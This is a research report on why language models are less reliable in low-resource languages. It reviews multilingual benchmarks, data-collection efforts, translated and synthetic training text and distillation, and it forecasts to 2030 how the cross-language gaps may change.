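Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that seem to be missing altogether. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the 23 models together do no better than chance in both English and the original language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34.2% for Ghana, 30.0% for Nigeria and 25.3% for Ethiopia. Qatar's was higher, at 37.5%, but was based on only 259 questions, compared with 5,708 for Ghana and 8,406 for Nigeria.

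Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures. A model that knows nothing should still be right a quarter of the time, but on 16.6% of the Ghanaian questions the models did significantly worse than that. Either the models must share a misconception or the answer key must be wrong. On the other 17.6%, they did about as well as guessing, as one would expect if the facts were missing. For the Nigerian questions, the corresponding shares were 15.9% and 14.1%.

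Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia and Kenya, raises the same doubt. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score in Oromo, 27.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 23.3%. It would be odd for a strong commercial model to know nothing in Oromo, so errors in the questions or the answer key seem at least as likely an explanation.

The exams also differ in subject and difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using them to compare what models know about different countries. The concentration in Ghana and Nigeria is therefore good evidence of where to look for missing facts, but it doesn't reliably show how many are missing.

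#### Obscure facts in nine languages

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, found a wider difference with open questions. Their test, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. For each language, they based the general questions on the Wikipedia articles available in the most other languages, and the language-specific questions on articles available in no other language. GPT-4o wrote the questions and native speakers checked them, leaving 2,147 questions after the check.

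The score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. GPT-4o scored 90.2 on general facts and 37.6 on language-specific ones. Llama 3.1 rose from 52.7 at 8B to 83.7 at 70B on general facts, but only from 14.8 to 23.6 on language-specific ones. Translating the questions into English helped more with general facts than with language-specific ones.

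Some of this difference comes from the obscurity of the topics rather than the language. An article that exists in only one edition of Wikipedia is usually about something like a village or a minor politician, and models also struggle with obscure questions in English. But training data clearly matters too. On the language-specific questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, scored 52.4 and GPT-4o scored 24.0, although their scores on general facts in Chinese were almost the same. In Arabic, GPT-4o scored 38.9 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.0. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably know more.

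### Who is collecting more data?

The largest effort to collect more data began on 21 September 2026, when the Gates Foundation announced a partnership of 60 organisations. The partnership aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation. They also include the World Bank Group, Unicef, Senegal's digital ministry, and research groups such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all make widely used open-weight models, are not on the list.

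The signatories agreed to work on four things, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026):

- shared language data under open licences
- benchmarks that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications that any developer can use
- safeguards for privacy, consent and communities' control over their data

The announcement doesn't commit any signatory to a specific amount of data, level of accuracy or sum of money. Each contributes its own resources, and the partners will spend the first year deciding how to govern the coalition. A secretariat will track their promises, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). In the same story, Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic says that the company's products "lag in many African languages in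 particular". The partners could meet the goal as worded even if answers in those languages remained much less reliable than in English, so their choice of benchmarks matters a lot.

Much of the new data is speech. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. African Next Voices, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, has recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages, according to TRT Balkan's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages*. At 150 words a minute, that is about 81 million words, or an average of 4.5 million per language. That average is less than 1% of the Swahili text in FineWeb2. Speech collections like these can teach a model to understand speakers, but they are too small to add much factual knowledge.

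Other projects also pay for text and applications. Microsoft is working with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane to provide money and computing power for African-language projects on subjects such as maternal health, farming and access to justice. Devex reported that donors including the Gates Foundation, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada had earlier committed $10 million to African languages.

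Doubling the Swahili text in FineWeb2 would take about 570 million new words, or 5,700 books of 100,000 words each. By the ATLAS scaling law, that would lower a Swahili model's loss slightly more than making the model twelve times larger. Doubling the text for the smallest languages would take far fewer words. Some of the text needed already exists offline or in places that crawlers don't reach. For example, Romanou and colleagues obtained unpublished exam questions for INCLUDE-2.0 by paying native speakers 50 to 70 cents a question, plus bonuses, or crediting them as co-authors.

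## Can translated and synthetic text make up for missing data?

Machine-made text can give a low-resource language much of the general knowledge already in English text. It adds few local facts, and it works only where some model can already write the language well. Developers can translate English pretraining text, have a model write new text in the target language, train a small model on a stronger model's answers, or translate the examples they use after pretraining.

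Translating a fact that a model has already read in English may still be useful, because models share little knowledge between languages during pretraining. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted 2,048 invented facts in bilingual pretraining text, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. Reading a fact in the other language was worth only 1% to 2% as much as reading it in the test language for models with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much for one with 7 billion. At the higher rate, it takes about 17 mentions in the other language to match one in the test language.

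### Translating English pretraining text

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web pages, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The pages came from a collection that a classifier had rated as high quality. To test the translations, they trained models with about 2 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or HPLT 2.0, a corpus of ordinary web pages in the same languages. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score of the others after 28 billion tokens and scored about 15% higher by the end.

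Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may not come from translation itself. The English pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the HPLT pages, and that difference in quality could explain the whole gain. This might not matter to a developer, because an equally strict filter would leave very little native text in most languages. Most of the tests were also originally in English, and their questions tended to resemble the translated documents more than the native ones.

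None of the five languages is low-resource. The corpus has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish, but Idahl and colleagues didn't test whether training on that text improves a model's knowledge.

In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested languages with less text. They translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.8 trillion tokens. For the 12 languages with the most resources, Google's Gemma 4 31B translated each document whole and then scored its own translation from 0 to 100. Translations that scored below 75 went back to the model with a list of their errors, and the pipeline dropped any that failed again.

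The researchers then continued pretraining an NVIDIA model for 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. The baseline used public corpora, which already included some translated Wikipedia text. A mix of natural web text and the new translations raised accuracy from 63.2% to 64.5% on MILU, the test built from Indian exam questions, and from 67.7% to 75.7% on school mathematics.

The effect was larger when they trained on one language at a time and compared the mix with web text alone.

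| Translated text available | Punjabi, exam questions | Punjabi, mathematics | Malayalam, exam questions | Malayalam, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| 10 billion tokens | 63.1 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| 30 billion tokens | 65.8 | 79.8 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| 50 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 64.0 | 78.5 |

In Punjabi, 30 billion tokens of translated text cut errors by 16% on exam questions and 39% in mathematics. Mathematics may have gained more because practice in Punjabi helped the model use skills it had already learned in English. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 billion tokens. Each model was trained only once, and the amount of repetition may also have varied, so differences of about a point mean little.

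Translations seem to work best alongside native text. In an earlier comparison by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, training on older translated text alone gave a MILU score of 60.8%, compared with 62.0% for natural web text and 63.3% for a mix of public sources of both kinds. This roughly matches earlier studies. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained on machine translations consistently performed about as well as models trained on native text.

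Translated text also has to match the way people write. Many Malayalam speakers type in Latin letters. The model trained on translations in Malayalam script scored 64.0% on exam questions in that script but 47.0% on the same questions in Latin letters. A model trained on translations in Latin letters scored 64.4% on the Latin-letter version.

The ATLAS scaling law implies that translated text could improve a model's Swahili more than extra parameters would. For an 8-billion-parameter model that has already trained on all existing Swahili text, adding 100 billion tokens of translated Swahili would lower the loss by about 0.20, even if each were worth only half a natural token. That is a larger reduction than unlimited parameters would give, though nobody has run the experiment.

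### Writing new text in the language

A model can also write documents directly in the target language. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) produced 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, mostly this way. They gave a model a web page, a short description of an imaginary person or a solved mathematics problem, and asked for a textbook section, blog post or story based on it. Filters then removed text that was repetitive, clumsy or in the wrong language.

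They found that the new text could stand in for web text, but their tests can't show whether it adds knowledge. In one test, two models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same mix except for the Indian-language part, which was web text for one and synthetic text for the other. The models scored 28.3% and 28.2% on MILU. In another test, meant to imitate a language with little text, one model trained on the same 15 billion tokens of web text several times, while another trained on them and then moved on to synthetic text. The scores were 23.5% and 23.6%. MILU questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%, and all of these scores are close to that.

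About 70% of the text in BhashaKritika started from English documents. Manoj and colleagues also tried a method better suited to local facts. They listed more than 10,000 Indian topics from Wikipedia's categories, picked those their existing text didn't cover, searched the web for each one and had a model write text from the results. This produced 0.13 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the corpus.

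### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher". In *From LLM to NMT* (2024), an early example for a low-resource language, Claude 3 Opus translated 7,996 sentences of Yoruba news into English for $46.06. A small translation model trained partly on these translations scored 44.2 on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a human translation. Google Translate scored 42.0, and NLLB-54B, Meta's much larger translation model, scored 43.3. The student already scored 43.2 before training on Claude's translations, so the translations added about one point.

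Claude was much better at translating into English than out of it, beating NLLB-54B on 56% of language pairs into English but only 33% out of English. Making pretraining text for Yoruba requires translating out of English, the harder direction.

*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) extended distillation to general question answering in 54 low-resource languages for under $50 per language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote questions and answers and translated 15,000 English conversations. A small IBM model was then trained on the resulting text, 23 to 77 million tokens per language. Its average accuracy rose by 9.9 points on Belebele, a reading test, but only 1.9 points on Global-MMLU. In the 14 languages that Devine and colleagues studied most closely, including Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, accuracy on Global-MMLU rose from 33.7% to 35.3%. After a correction for guessing, that means the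 model knew about 14% of the answers, up from 12%.

The student model got better at reading and writing these languages but learned few facts. This is unsurprising, since the Indian models that did gain knowledge had trained on hundreds of times as much text in their languages.

Teacher models can also be less reliable in these languages. Kim (2026), in *Knowing When to Teach*, studied models learning multilingual mathematics from a teacher that had seen the solution. As the student's mistakes piled up, the teacher tended to follow them instead of correcting them, and this happened earlier in lower-resource languages. Using the teacher only while it could still reach the right answer from the student's work so far improved results, especially in low- and medium-resource languages.

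### Adding languages after pretraining

Translating post-training examples involves far less text than translating a pretraining corpus. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) did 220 training runs with Qwen 3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B and Gemma 3 at 1B and 4B. They trained on up to ten languages, using the same examples translated into each. One dataset had 10,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other had 3,174 requests that the model had to turn into correct software calls (API calling).

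Adding one language to English-only training raised accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in API calling. English improved too, by 3.4 and 0.9 points, so the absolute gap narrowed by roughly 5 and 8 points. As training included more languages, accuracy kept rising in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu) but levelled off in the high-resource ones.

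The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Its API calling improved up to four training languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group, then declined slightly. The 1.7B and 8B versions did not decline, which fits the idea that the curse of multilinguality mostly affects small models.

In a regression on all the runs, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 30 points of extra overall accuracy, compared with about 9 for including the test language in training. The regression doesn't show whether size narrowed the gap between languages, because it estimates one effect of size for all of them.

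Neither task tests factual recall. A few thousand translated examples can teach a model to use its skills in Swahili, but they contain almost no facts about the world.

### What translated text leaves out

Translation can't supply facts that English sources lack, including most facts tied to a particular region. Idahl and colleagues measured this in Norwegian by comparing models trained on translations with models trained on native text. The native-text models were better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. They also did better on average across 33 Norwegian test settings. But the translated-text models eventually did better on Norwegian versions of English tests of common sense and elementary science.

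So the same corpus can look better or worse than native text depending on who wrote the test. The Punjabi results are more encouraging because the exam questions come from India. But the study doesn't separate questions about Indian history or customs from questions about subjects like chemistry, so it is unclear how much local knowledge the translations added.

Translated text also tends to use fewer distinct words and to copy its sentence structures from English. When DeepSeek V3.1 rated the fluency of the models in the MultiSynt/MT study, those trained on translations did as well as those trained on native text, or better. Human judges more often preferred the native-text models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text models only in Norwegian Bokmål. The human comparison is weak evidence because it includes only 482 judgements, half of them in Swedish, but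 it is a reason to distrust fluency ratings from a model.

Training on unnatural text could affect a model's factual accuracy as well as its style. Du and colleagues found that models answer questions translated by another model more accurately than questions translated by a person. A model trained mostly on translations might therefore do well on translated tests but worse when a Punjabi speaker asks in everyday Punjabi, though none of these studies tested this.

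### Languages that no model writes well

A model produces less usable text in the languages it writes less well. In the Indian pipeline, 93% of the accepted Hindi text passed at the first attempt, but only 57% of the accepted Kannada did. The researchers used a specialised translator for the ten languages with the fewest resources, and they have not yet established how well the automatic quality scores for those languages match native speakers' judgements.

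The automatic judge also misses some errors that affect facts. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested it by planting errors in translations, it was worst at detecting omitted information and leftover English. Undetected omissions remove facts from the corpus. The judge was also the model that had written most of the translations, so it may have rated them too leniently.

Direct generation has similar problems. In a pilot by Manoj and colleagues, the filters discarded 17% of the Gujarati text that models wrote from English documents, compared with under 1% of the Bengali. In one case, the model wrote in Telugu instead of Gujarati because the article mentioned the government of Telangana, a Telugu-speaking state.

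Synthetic text helps only if the model generating it already understands the language fairly well, which *TopXGen* (2025), a paper on synthetic data for translation, lists as a limitation. Devine and colleagues mostly left out languages with fewer than 50,000 documents in FineWeb2 because their teacher model couldn't write them reliably. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to create extra training examples for languages with almost no text. For Kalamang, spoken by a small community in Indonesia, this raised the chrF++ translation score from 12.7 to 14.7, which is still too low for the translator to produce a useful corpus.

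### When machine-written text returns as training data

Once synthetic text is public, people can copy it onto web pages and into encyclopedia articles, where later crawls will collect it as if a person had written it. The risk is much greater for small languages. If 1% of the translated text in MultiSynt/MT ended up on ordinary web pages and a future crawl gathered all of it, that text would make up about 65% of the Maltese in a corpus like HPLT 3.0, but only about 0.2% of the German. Idahl and colleagues label their corpus as synthetic, but the label disappears when someone copies the text.

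Correct translations of good English pages would do little harm if they returned as training data. The danger is that translations bury the small amount of native text that holds local facts, and that mistakes multiply. About two-fifths of the Indian corpus's English source material consists of questions and answers that a model wrote from web pages, so one false answer could end up in 22 languages. Comparing those languages would not expose the error, because they would all repeat it.

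Fact-checking tools could inherit the same mistakes. According to *FactNet*, a checker trained on model-written claims may learn patterns in the model's writing instead of learning to compare claims with human sources. This risk and the risk from recycled translations are both plausible, but these studies don't measure either one. The automatically generated stubs in Lombard text are a real precedent, but they are much simpler than a modern model's writing, so they provide little evidence of how often its errors spread.

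### Do larger teachers produce better training data?

If larger models made better teachers, scale would indirectly help low-resource languages, even in small models. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) tested this with ten teachers, six languages and 240 student models. Each teacher's score combines the quality of its data with how much its students improved on knowledge questions, chat and mathematics. A score of zero means an average teacher.

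| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.36 |

Llama 3.1 70B was a worse teacher than a Gemma model with less than a tenth of its parameters, so choosing the largest available model is a bad rule. Within each family, the larger model was better on average, but Gemma 3 12B was a better teacher than Gemma 3 27B when the students were versions of Qwen 3 8B. The six languages were Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, all of which have plenty of text.

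The translator's size mattered even less for pretraining text. Idahl and colleagues compared small translation systems of roughly 75 to 230 million parameters with a 72-billion-parameter model. In Swedish, the one language in which they could compare all their systems, models trained on either kind of translation got almost the same test scores. The larger translator mainly made the trained models more fluent.

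Larger and newer models probably help most by making synthetic text usable in more languages. Claude's exam scores in Yoruba, for example, have risen steeply since 2024. Reading exam questions is easier than writing good Yoruba, but a language that had no competent teacher model two years ago may well have one now. Kalamang still has almost no material for a teacher model to learn from.

Synthetic text from a better teacher model is also limited by what that model has learned. Even strong commercial models get many region-specific facts wrong, and text they generate without source documents would repeat those errors. Generating text from retrieved documents, as Manoj and colleagues did for Indian topics, avoids some of these mistakes, but only if the facts are already written down where a search can find them.

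## How likely are the gaps to shrink, persist or widen by 2030?

The gap on translated exam questions will probably halve by the end of 2028. The gap on facts recorded mainly in local sources will probably not halve even by 2030. The other three forecasts below fall in between. All the probabilities are the author's judgments.

Nobody appears to have published a numerical forecast of the reliability gap between languages. The nearest evidence is forecasts of scores on English tests, which have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong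 forecasting records) had also underestimated progress on three older tests, including MMLU. These errors are a reason to expect high scores by 2030, but they don't show that other languages will catch up with English.

### Method and resolution rules

Each forecast starts from a published gap and a calculation of how far that gap would shrink if scores rose but the lower-scoring language's handicap, measured as an odds ratio, stayed the same. The forecast also depends on a judgment about whether the handicap itself will change.

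"Halved" means that the gap is at most half its baseline. "Widened" means that it is more than a tenth larger, so that noise alone seldom counts as widening. "Smaller change" covers everything in between. Models answer from memory, without web search, except on the agent tasks. These are the five quantities and the tests that would resolve them:

- **Translated multiple-choice tests.** The test is Global-MMLU in Yoruba, and the model is Anthropic's newest Sonnet, or its successor at a similar price. The gap is the shortfall from 100% in the relative score. If Anthropic stops publishing the figure, an independent run at the highest effort setting counts.
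- **Wrong answers to open questions.** The test is the FactNet experiment with 2,000 facts, run on the best commercial model. The gap is the rate of false answers in the lowest tier of languages minus the rate in English.
- **Region-embedded facts.** The test is INCLUDE-2.0. Strong models do better on these questions in the original language than in English, so comparing the two languages would show no gap. The gap is instead accuracy on region-anchored questions minus accuracy on region-embedded ones, both in the original language. It is an average over the best-scoring models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because no single model is best everywhere. Romanou and colleagues found that the overall leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, lost to another model in 36 of 91 languages.
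- **Multi-step agent tasks.** The test is BabelArena, and the gap is the best model's success rate at a single attempt in high-resource languages minus its rate in low-resource ones.
- **Languages with almost no web text.** The test is IrokoBench, and the gap is the best model's English score minus its average score in Ewe, Twi and Wolof.

The table gives each probability in percent, in the order halved / smaller change / widened.

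| Quantity | Baseline gap | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated multiple-choice tests | 6.4% (Sonnet 5.5) | 70 / 25 / 5 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
| Wrong answers to open questions | 21.7 points (GPT-4o) | 45 / 45 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Region-embedded facts | 13.7 points (three models of 2026) | 15 / 65 / 20 | 30 / 55 / 15 |
| Multi-step agent tasks | 6.5 points (Claude Opus 4.8) | 40 / 45 / 15 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
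| Languages with almost no web text | 49.2 points (GPT-4o) | 40 / 45 / 15 | 55 / 35 / 10 |

Two of the baselines come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because nobody has published newer figures on the same tests, so some of the forecast narrowing has probably happened already. If those two rows started from today's best models, the chance of halving the gap by 2030 would be perhaps 15 percentage points lower.

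### Reasons for the probabilities

#### Wrong answers to open questions

If the handicap stayed the same, the gap on the FactNet questions would halve once the rate of false answers in English fell from GPT-4o's 22.4% to just under 8%. That seems likely by 2030 but less certain by 2028.

The main uncertainty is how often models will decline to answer. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open medical questions in nine languages and counted responses that explicitly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of the time and GPT-4o 0.44%, with GPT-4o's highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). Models that almost always answer have a lot of room to make fewer false statements by declining more often, but the gap will grow if developers teach them to decline mainly in English. The prompt also affects how often models decline. Claude Mythos Preview chose "unsure" for more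 than half of a set of obscure questions when that was an option, so whoever resolves this forecast should use the original FactNet prompt.

The results of Thoresen and Smart provide no newer baseline, because they cover only open-weight models answering from a supplied passage.

#### Region-embedded facts

This gap has grown between generations of recent open-weight models, from 21.6 points for Gemma 3 27B to 23.0 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 19.6 for Qwen 3 32B to 23.9 for Qwen 3.5 27B. In each pair, the newer model is about the same size as the older one or smaller. The newer models improved on widely documented facts but gained less, or nothing, on local ones.

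The strongest commercial models have smaller gaps, because their scores on widely documented facts have less room to rise. If the handicap stays constant, the gap will halve when accuracy on region-anchored questions reaches about 94%, up from 85% now. Errors in the answer keys may make 94% unreachable. INCLUDE-2.0 is public, so its questions could leak into training data, which would raise scores without making models more reliable on other local facts.

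#### Agent tasks

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted 699 tasks from four existing agent tests into 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips and answering customers under company rules. All five models tested did worse in low-resource languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Telugu, than in high-resource ones.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
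|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 44.8 | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 44.7 | 6.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 36.4 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 40.1 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 36.8 | 8.5 points |

If the handicap stayed constant, Claude's gap would halve when its success rate in high-resource languages reached 87%. Agent scores have risen fast enough that this is plausible by 2028 and likely by 2030.

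The handicap may also shrink, because much of it seems to come from behavior that training can change. Caciolai and colleagues sorted failed runs by the first check each one failed. For three models, errors in quantities and categories were about as common in other languages as in English. Nearly all the extra failures in other languages came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor reply. *LoWAgent* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, reports that training open-weight models on a small number of its tasks raised their scores a lot, with larger gains in low-resource languages than in English.

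Caciolai and colleagues' test would be a poor choice for resolving this forecast. In tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in English but never in translation, 59% of the failures came from translation defects and 8% from the grader. If nobody fixes those faults, roughly 6 points of the model's 9.1-point gap would remain even if it made no mistakes. BabelArena has a similar but probably smaller weakness. Kuang and colleagues ran the English and translated versions side by side to find faults, and people reviewed the results. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the translations into low-resource languages 3.9 out of 5 on average.

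Even if agents succeeded equally often in every language, they would be less useful in low-resource languages because users would pay more. On one of the four tests, agents working in those languages read 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens as in English for the same tasks.

#### Languages with almost no web text

GPT-4o averaged 38.2% in Ewe, Twi and Wolof, compared with 87.4% in English. To halve that gap, a model would have to bring it below 25 points, which means scoring about 70% in the three languages if English reaches 95%. Scores can rise quickly from a very low start, as Haiku's did in Yoruba, but Yoruba has more text than these three languages and is among the languages that developers test. If a model gained nothing in the three languages while English improved to 95%, the gap would widen to about 57 points.

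IrokoBench can't represent the thousands of languages that have no benchmark. Languages with a benchmark also tend to have researchers working on them, so progress in Ewe, which IrokoBench covers, probably overstates progress in languages with even less text.

### Working through the Yoruba forecast

Anthropic's Sonnet models have the longest record. If the shortfall shrinks by a constant proportion each month, then

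halving time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(first shortfall ÷ last shortfall).

The projections start from Sonnet 5.5's 6.4% shortfall in November 2026, 25 months before the end of 2028 and 49 months before the end of 2030.

| Part of the record | Shortfall | Halving time | Projected for 2028 | Projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 to Sonnet 5.5 (25 months) | 35.1 to 6.4 | 10 months | 1.2 | 0.2 |
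| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 (14 months) | 20.3 to 6.4 | 8 months | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 (7 months) | 23.3 to 20.3 | 35 months | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Halving the gap requires a shortfall of 3.2% or less. The shortfall in the first two rows is well within that limit by 2028, which, taken at face value, justifies a probability of about 95%. In the third row, the shortfall is still above the limit in 2028 but reaches it by 2030.

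Only the slow row compares models on one test under similar conditions. The other two rows also reflect Anthropic's switch to Global-MMLU and to maximum effort. On the old test, Claude Mythos Preview's average shortfall was a little over half of Opus 4.1's, but Mythos Preview belongs to a higher tier, so this doesn't show how much the switch mattered. In Anthropic's November table, the average shortfall across the 14 languages is also about half as large for Fable 5.2 (0.6%) as for Opus 5.5 (1.1%), which is one tier lower. The higher tier could therefore explain all of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.1.

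Still, the fast rate deserves more weight, because Sonnet has two years to get its shortfall slightly below the 3.7% that Opus 5.5 has already reached, and cheaper models usually catch up with older expensive ones. The forecast gives the fast rate a weight of three-quarters and the slow rate a quarter. If the slow rate is right, the chance of halving is about 30% by 2028 and 70% by 2030. The combined chance is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 79%, by 2028 and 89% by 2030.

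Bad translations and wrong answer keys could stop the shortfall from reaching zero. Fable 5.2's shortfall is 1.5%, so the part that no model can remove is probably no larger than that. If it is 1.5%, the slow path reaches 4.5% in 2028 and 3.4% in 2030, just missing the target. This lowers the chance of meeting the target at the slow rate to 20% by 2028 and 45% by 2030, and the overall chance to 76% and 83%.

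A halved gap on a test where scores are already near the maximum may also be weak evidence about harder questions. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic tasks of adjustable complexity. On the simplest versions, models scored near 100% in every language, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity. As models improve, the gap may move to harder tasks that Global-MMLU doesn't include.

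**Selective reporting.** Companies choose what they publish and when. In June 2026, Anthropic's page still listed no model newer than Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, although the company had since released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so the series has no data for the year in which most of the improvement seems to have happened. Also in June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which is made of regional exams. The September system card for Fable 5.1 left out INCLUDE, the test on which Mythos 5 had scored lowest. There may be an innocent reason, but selective records tend to look better than complete ones. Subtracting 5 points for this gives 71% and 78%, which round to 70% and 80%.

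### If only scale changed

The second forecast assumes that developers make each baseline model ten times larger by the end of 2030, train it for longer and keep everything else the same, including the mix of languages, tokenizer, later training and tools. The probabilities are again in the order halved / smaller change / widened.

| Quantity | All changes, 2030 | Scale alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
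| Translated multiple-choice tests | 80 / 15 / 5 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| Wrong answers to open questions | 60 / 30 / 10 | 25 / 55 / 20 |
| Region-embedded facts | 30 / 55 / 15 | 5 / 65 / 30 |
| Multi-step agent tasks | 60 / 30 / 10 | 15 / 50 / 35 |
| Languages with almost no web text | 55 / 35 / 10 | 10 / 60 / 30 |

Scale alone would probably narrow the gaps less, because most of the recent narrowing seems to have other causes. For example, Haiku 5.5 has a smaller shortfall in Yoruba than Opus 4.1, which is older and probably larger. A larger model trained on the same mix of languages would also still have too little text in Ewe or Swahili.

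The gap on translated tests is the most likely to shrink by 2030 because exam questions show the clearest benefit from model size, although the INCLUDE-2.0 regression leaves the size of that benefit very uncertain. The gap on agent tasks is much less likely to shrink, because the handicap was about the same for the weakest and strongest Qwen 3.5 models on Caciolai and colleagues' test. BabelArena scores are already around 50%, so even with a constant handicap that gap would eventually narrow as scores rise, but scale alone might not raise success rates to 87%.

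Region-embedded facts have the lowest chance of all, because in several families size helped more with widely documented facts than with local ones.

Developers rarely change only a model's size, so this forecast mainly shows how much of the expected progress depends on their other choices. If a company stopped investing in other languages and only built larger models, most of these gaps would probably remain more than half their current size.

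### The same forecasts under other measures

Four of the five rows use the absolute gap. The row for translated tests uses the relative score because Anthropic doesn't publish English accuracy. If Sonnet 5.5 scores 92% in English, its relative shortfall of 6.4% is an absolute gap of 5.9 points, and the forecast would barely change. Using relative scores for agent tasks would make it easier for Claude to halve its shortfall, which would take a success rate of about 78% instead of 87%.

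Using the error ratio changes the forecasts much more. Halving the ratio has to mean halving its excess over 1, since a ratio of 1 means both languages have the same error rate. These are the probabilities for the end of 2030.

| Quantity | Absolute gap or relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Translated multiple-choice tests | 80 / 15 / 5 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
| Wrong answers to open questions | 60 / 30 / 10 | 15 / 35 / 50 |
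| Region-embedded facts | 30 / 55 / 15 | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Multi-step agent tasks | 60 / 30 / 10 | 15 / 25 / 60 |
| Languages with almost no web text | 55 / 35 / 10 | 15 / 45 / 40 |

On the FactNet questions, GPT-4o's error rate was 1.97 times as high in the lowest language tier as in English. If the English rate of false answers fell to 7.7% and the handicap stayed the same, the lowest tier's rate would fall to 18.6%. The absolute gap would halve, but the error ratio would rise to 2.4. For agents, the ratio would rise from 1.13 to 1.25 as the absolute gap halved. So the most likely outcome for these two quantities is that people who use low-resource languages get far fewer errors than today, while English speakers' errors fall by a larger proportion.

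Translated tests are the exception because English scores on MMLU have little room left to rise. If the shortfall halved and Sonnet's English accuracy stayed at 92%, the error ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.37. If English accuracy also rose to 95%, the ratio would fall only to 1.61.

### Evidence that would change the forecasts

Each of these results would move a probability by at least ten points:

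- **Translated tests:** Someone runs Sonnet 4.5 on Global-MMLU at maximum effort. A Yoruba shortfall near 20%, as on the old test, would raise the chance of halving by 2028 from 70% to 80%. A shortfall below 9% would mean that most of the apparent progress came from the new test conditions, and would lower the chance to about 50%.
- **Wrong answers:** Someone runs the FactNet questions on a model from late 2026. A false-answer rate under 20% in the lowest tier would raise the chance of halving by 2028 from 45% to 65%. A rate above 35% would lower it to 25%.
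- **Region-embedded facts:** Local experts check the answer keys of the questions that every model fails. If more than a third of the keys are wrong, the chance of halving by 2030 falls from 30% to 20% on the published test, but rises to 40% on a corrected one.
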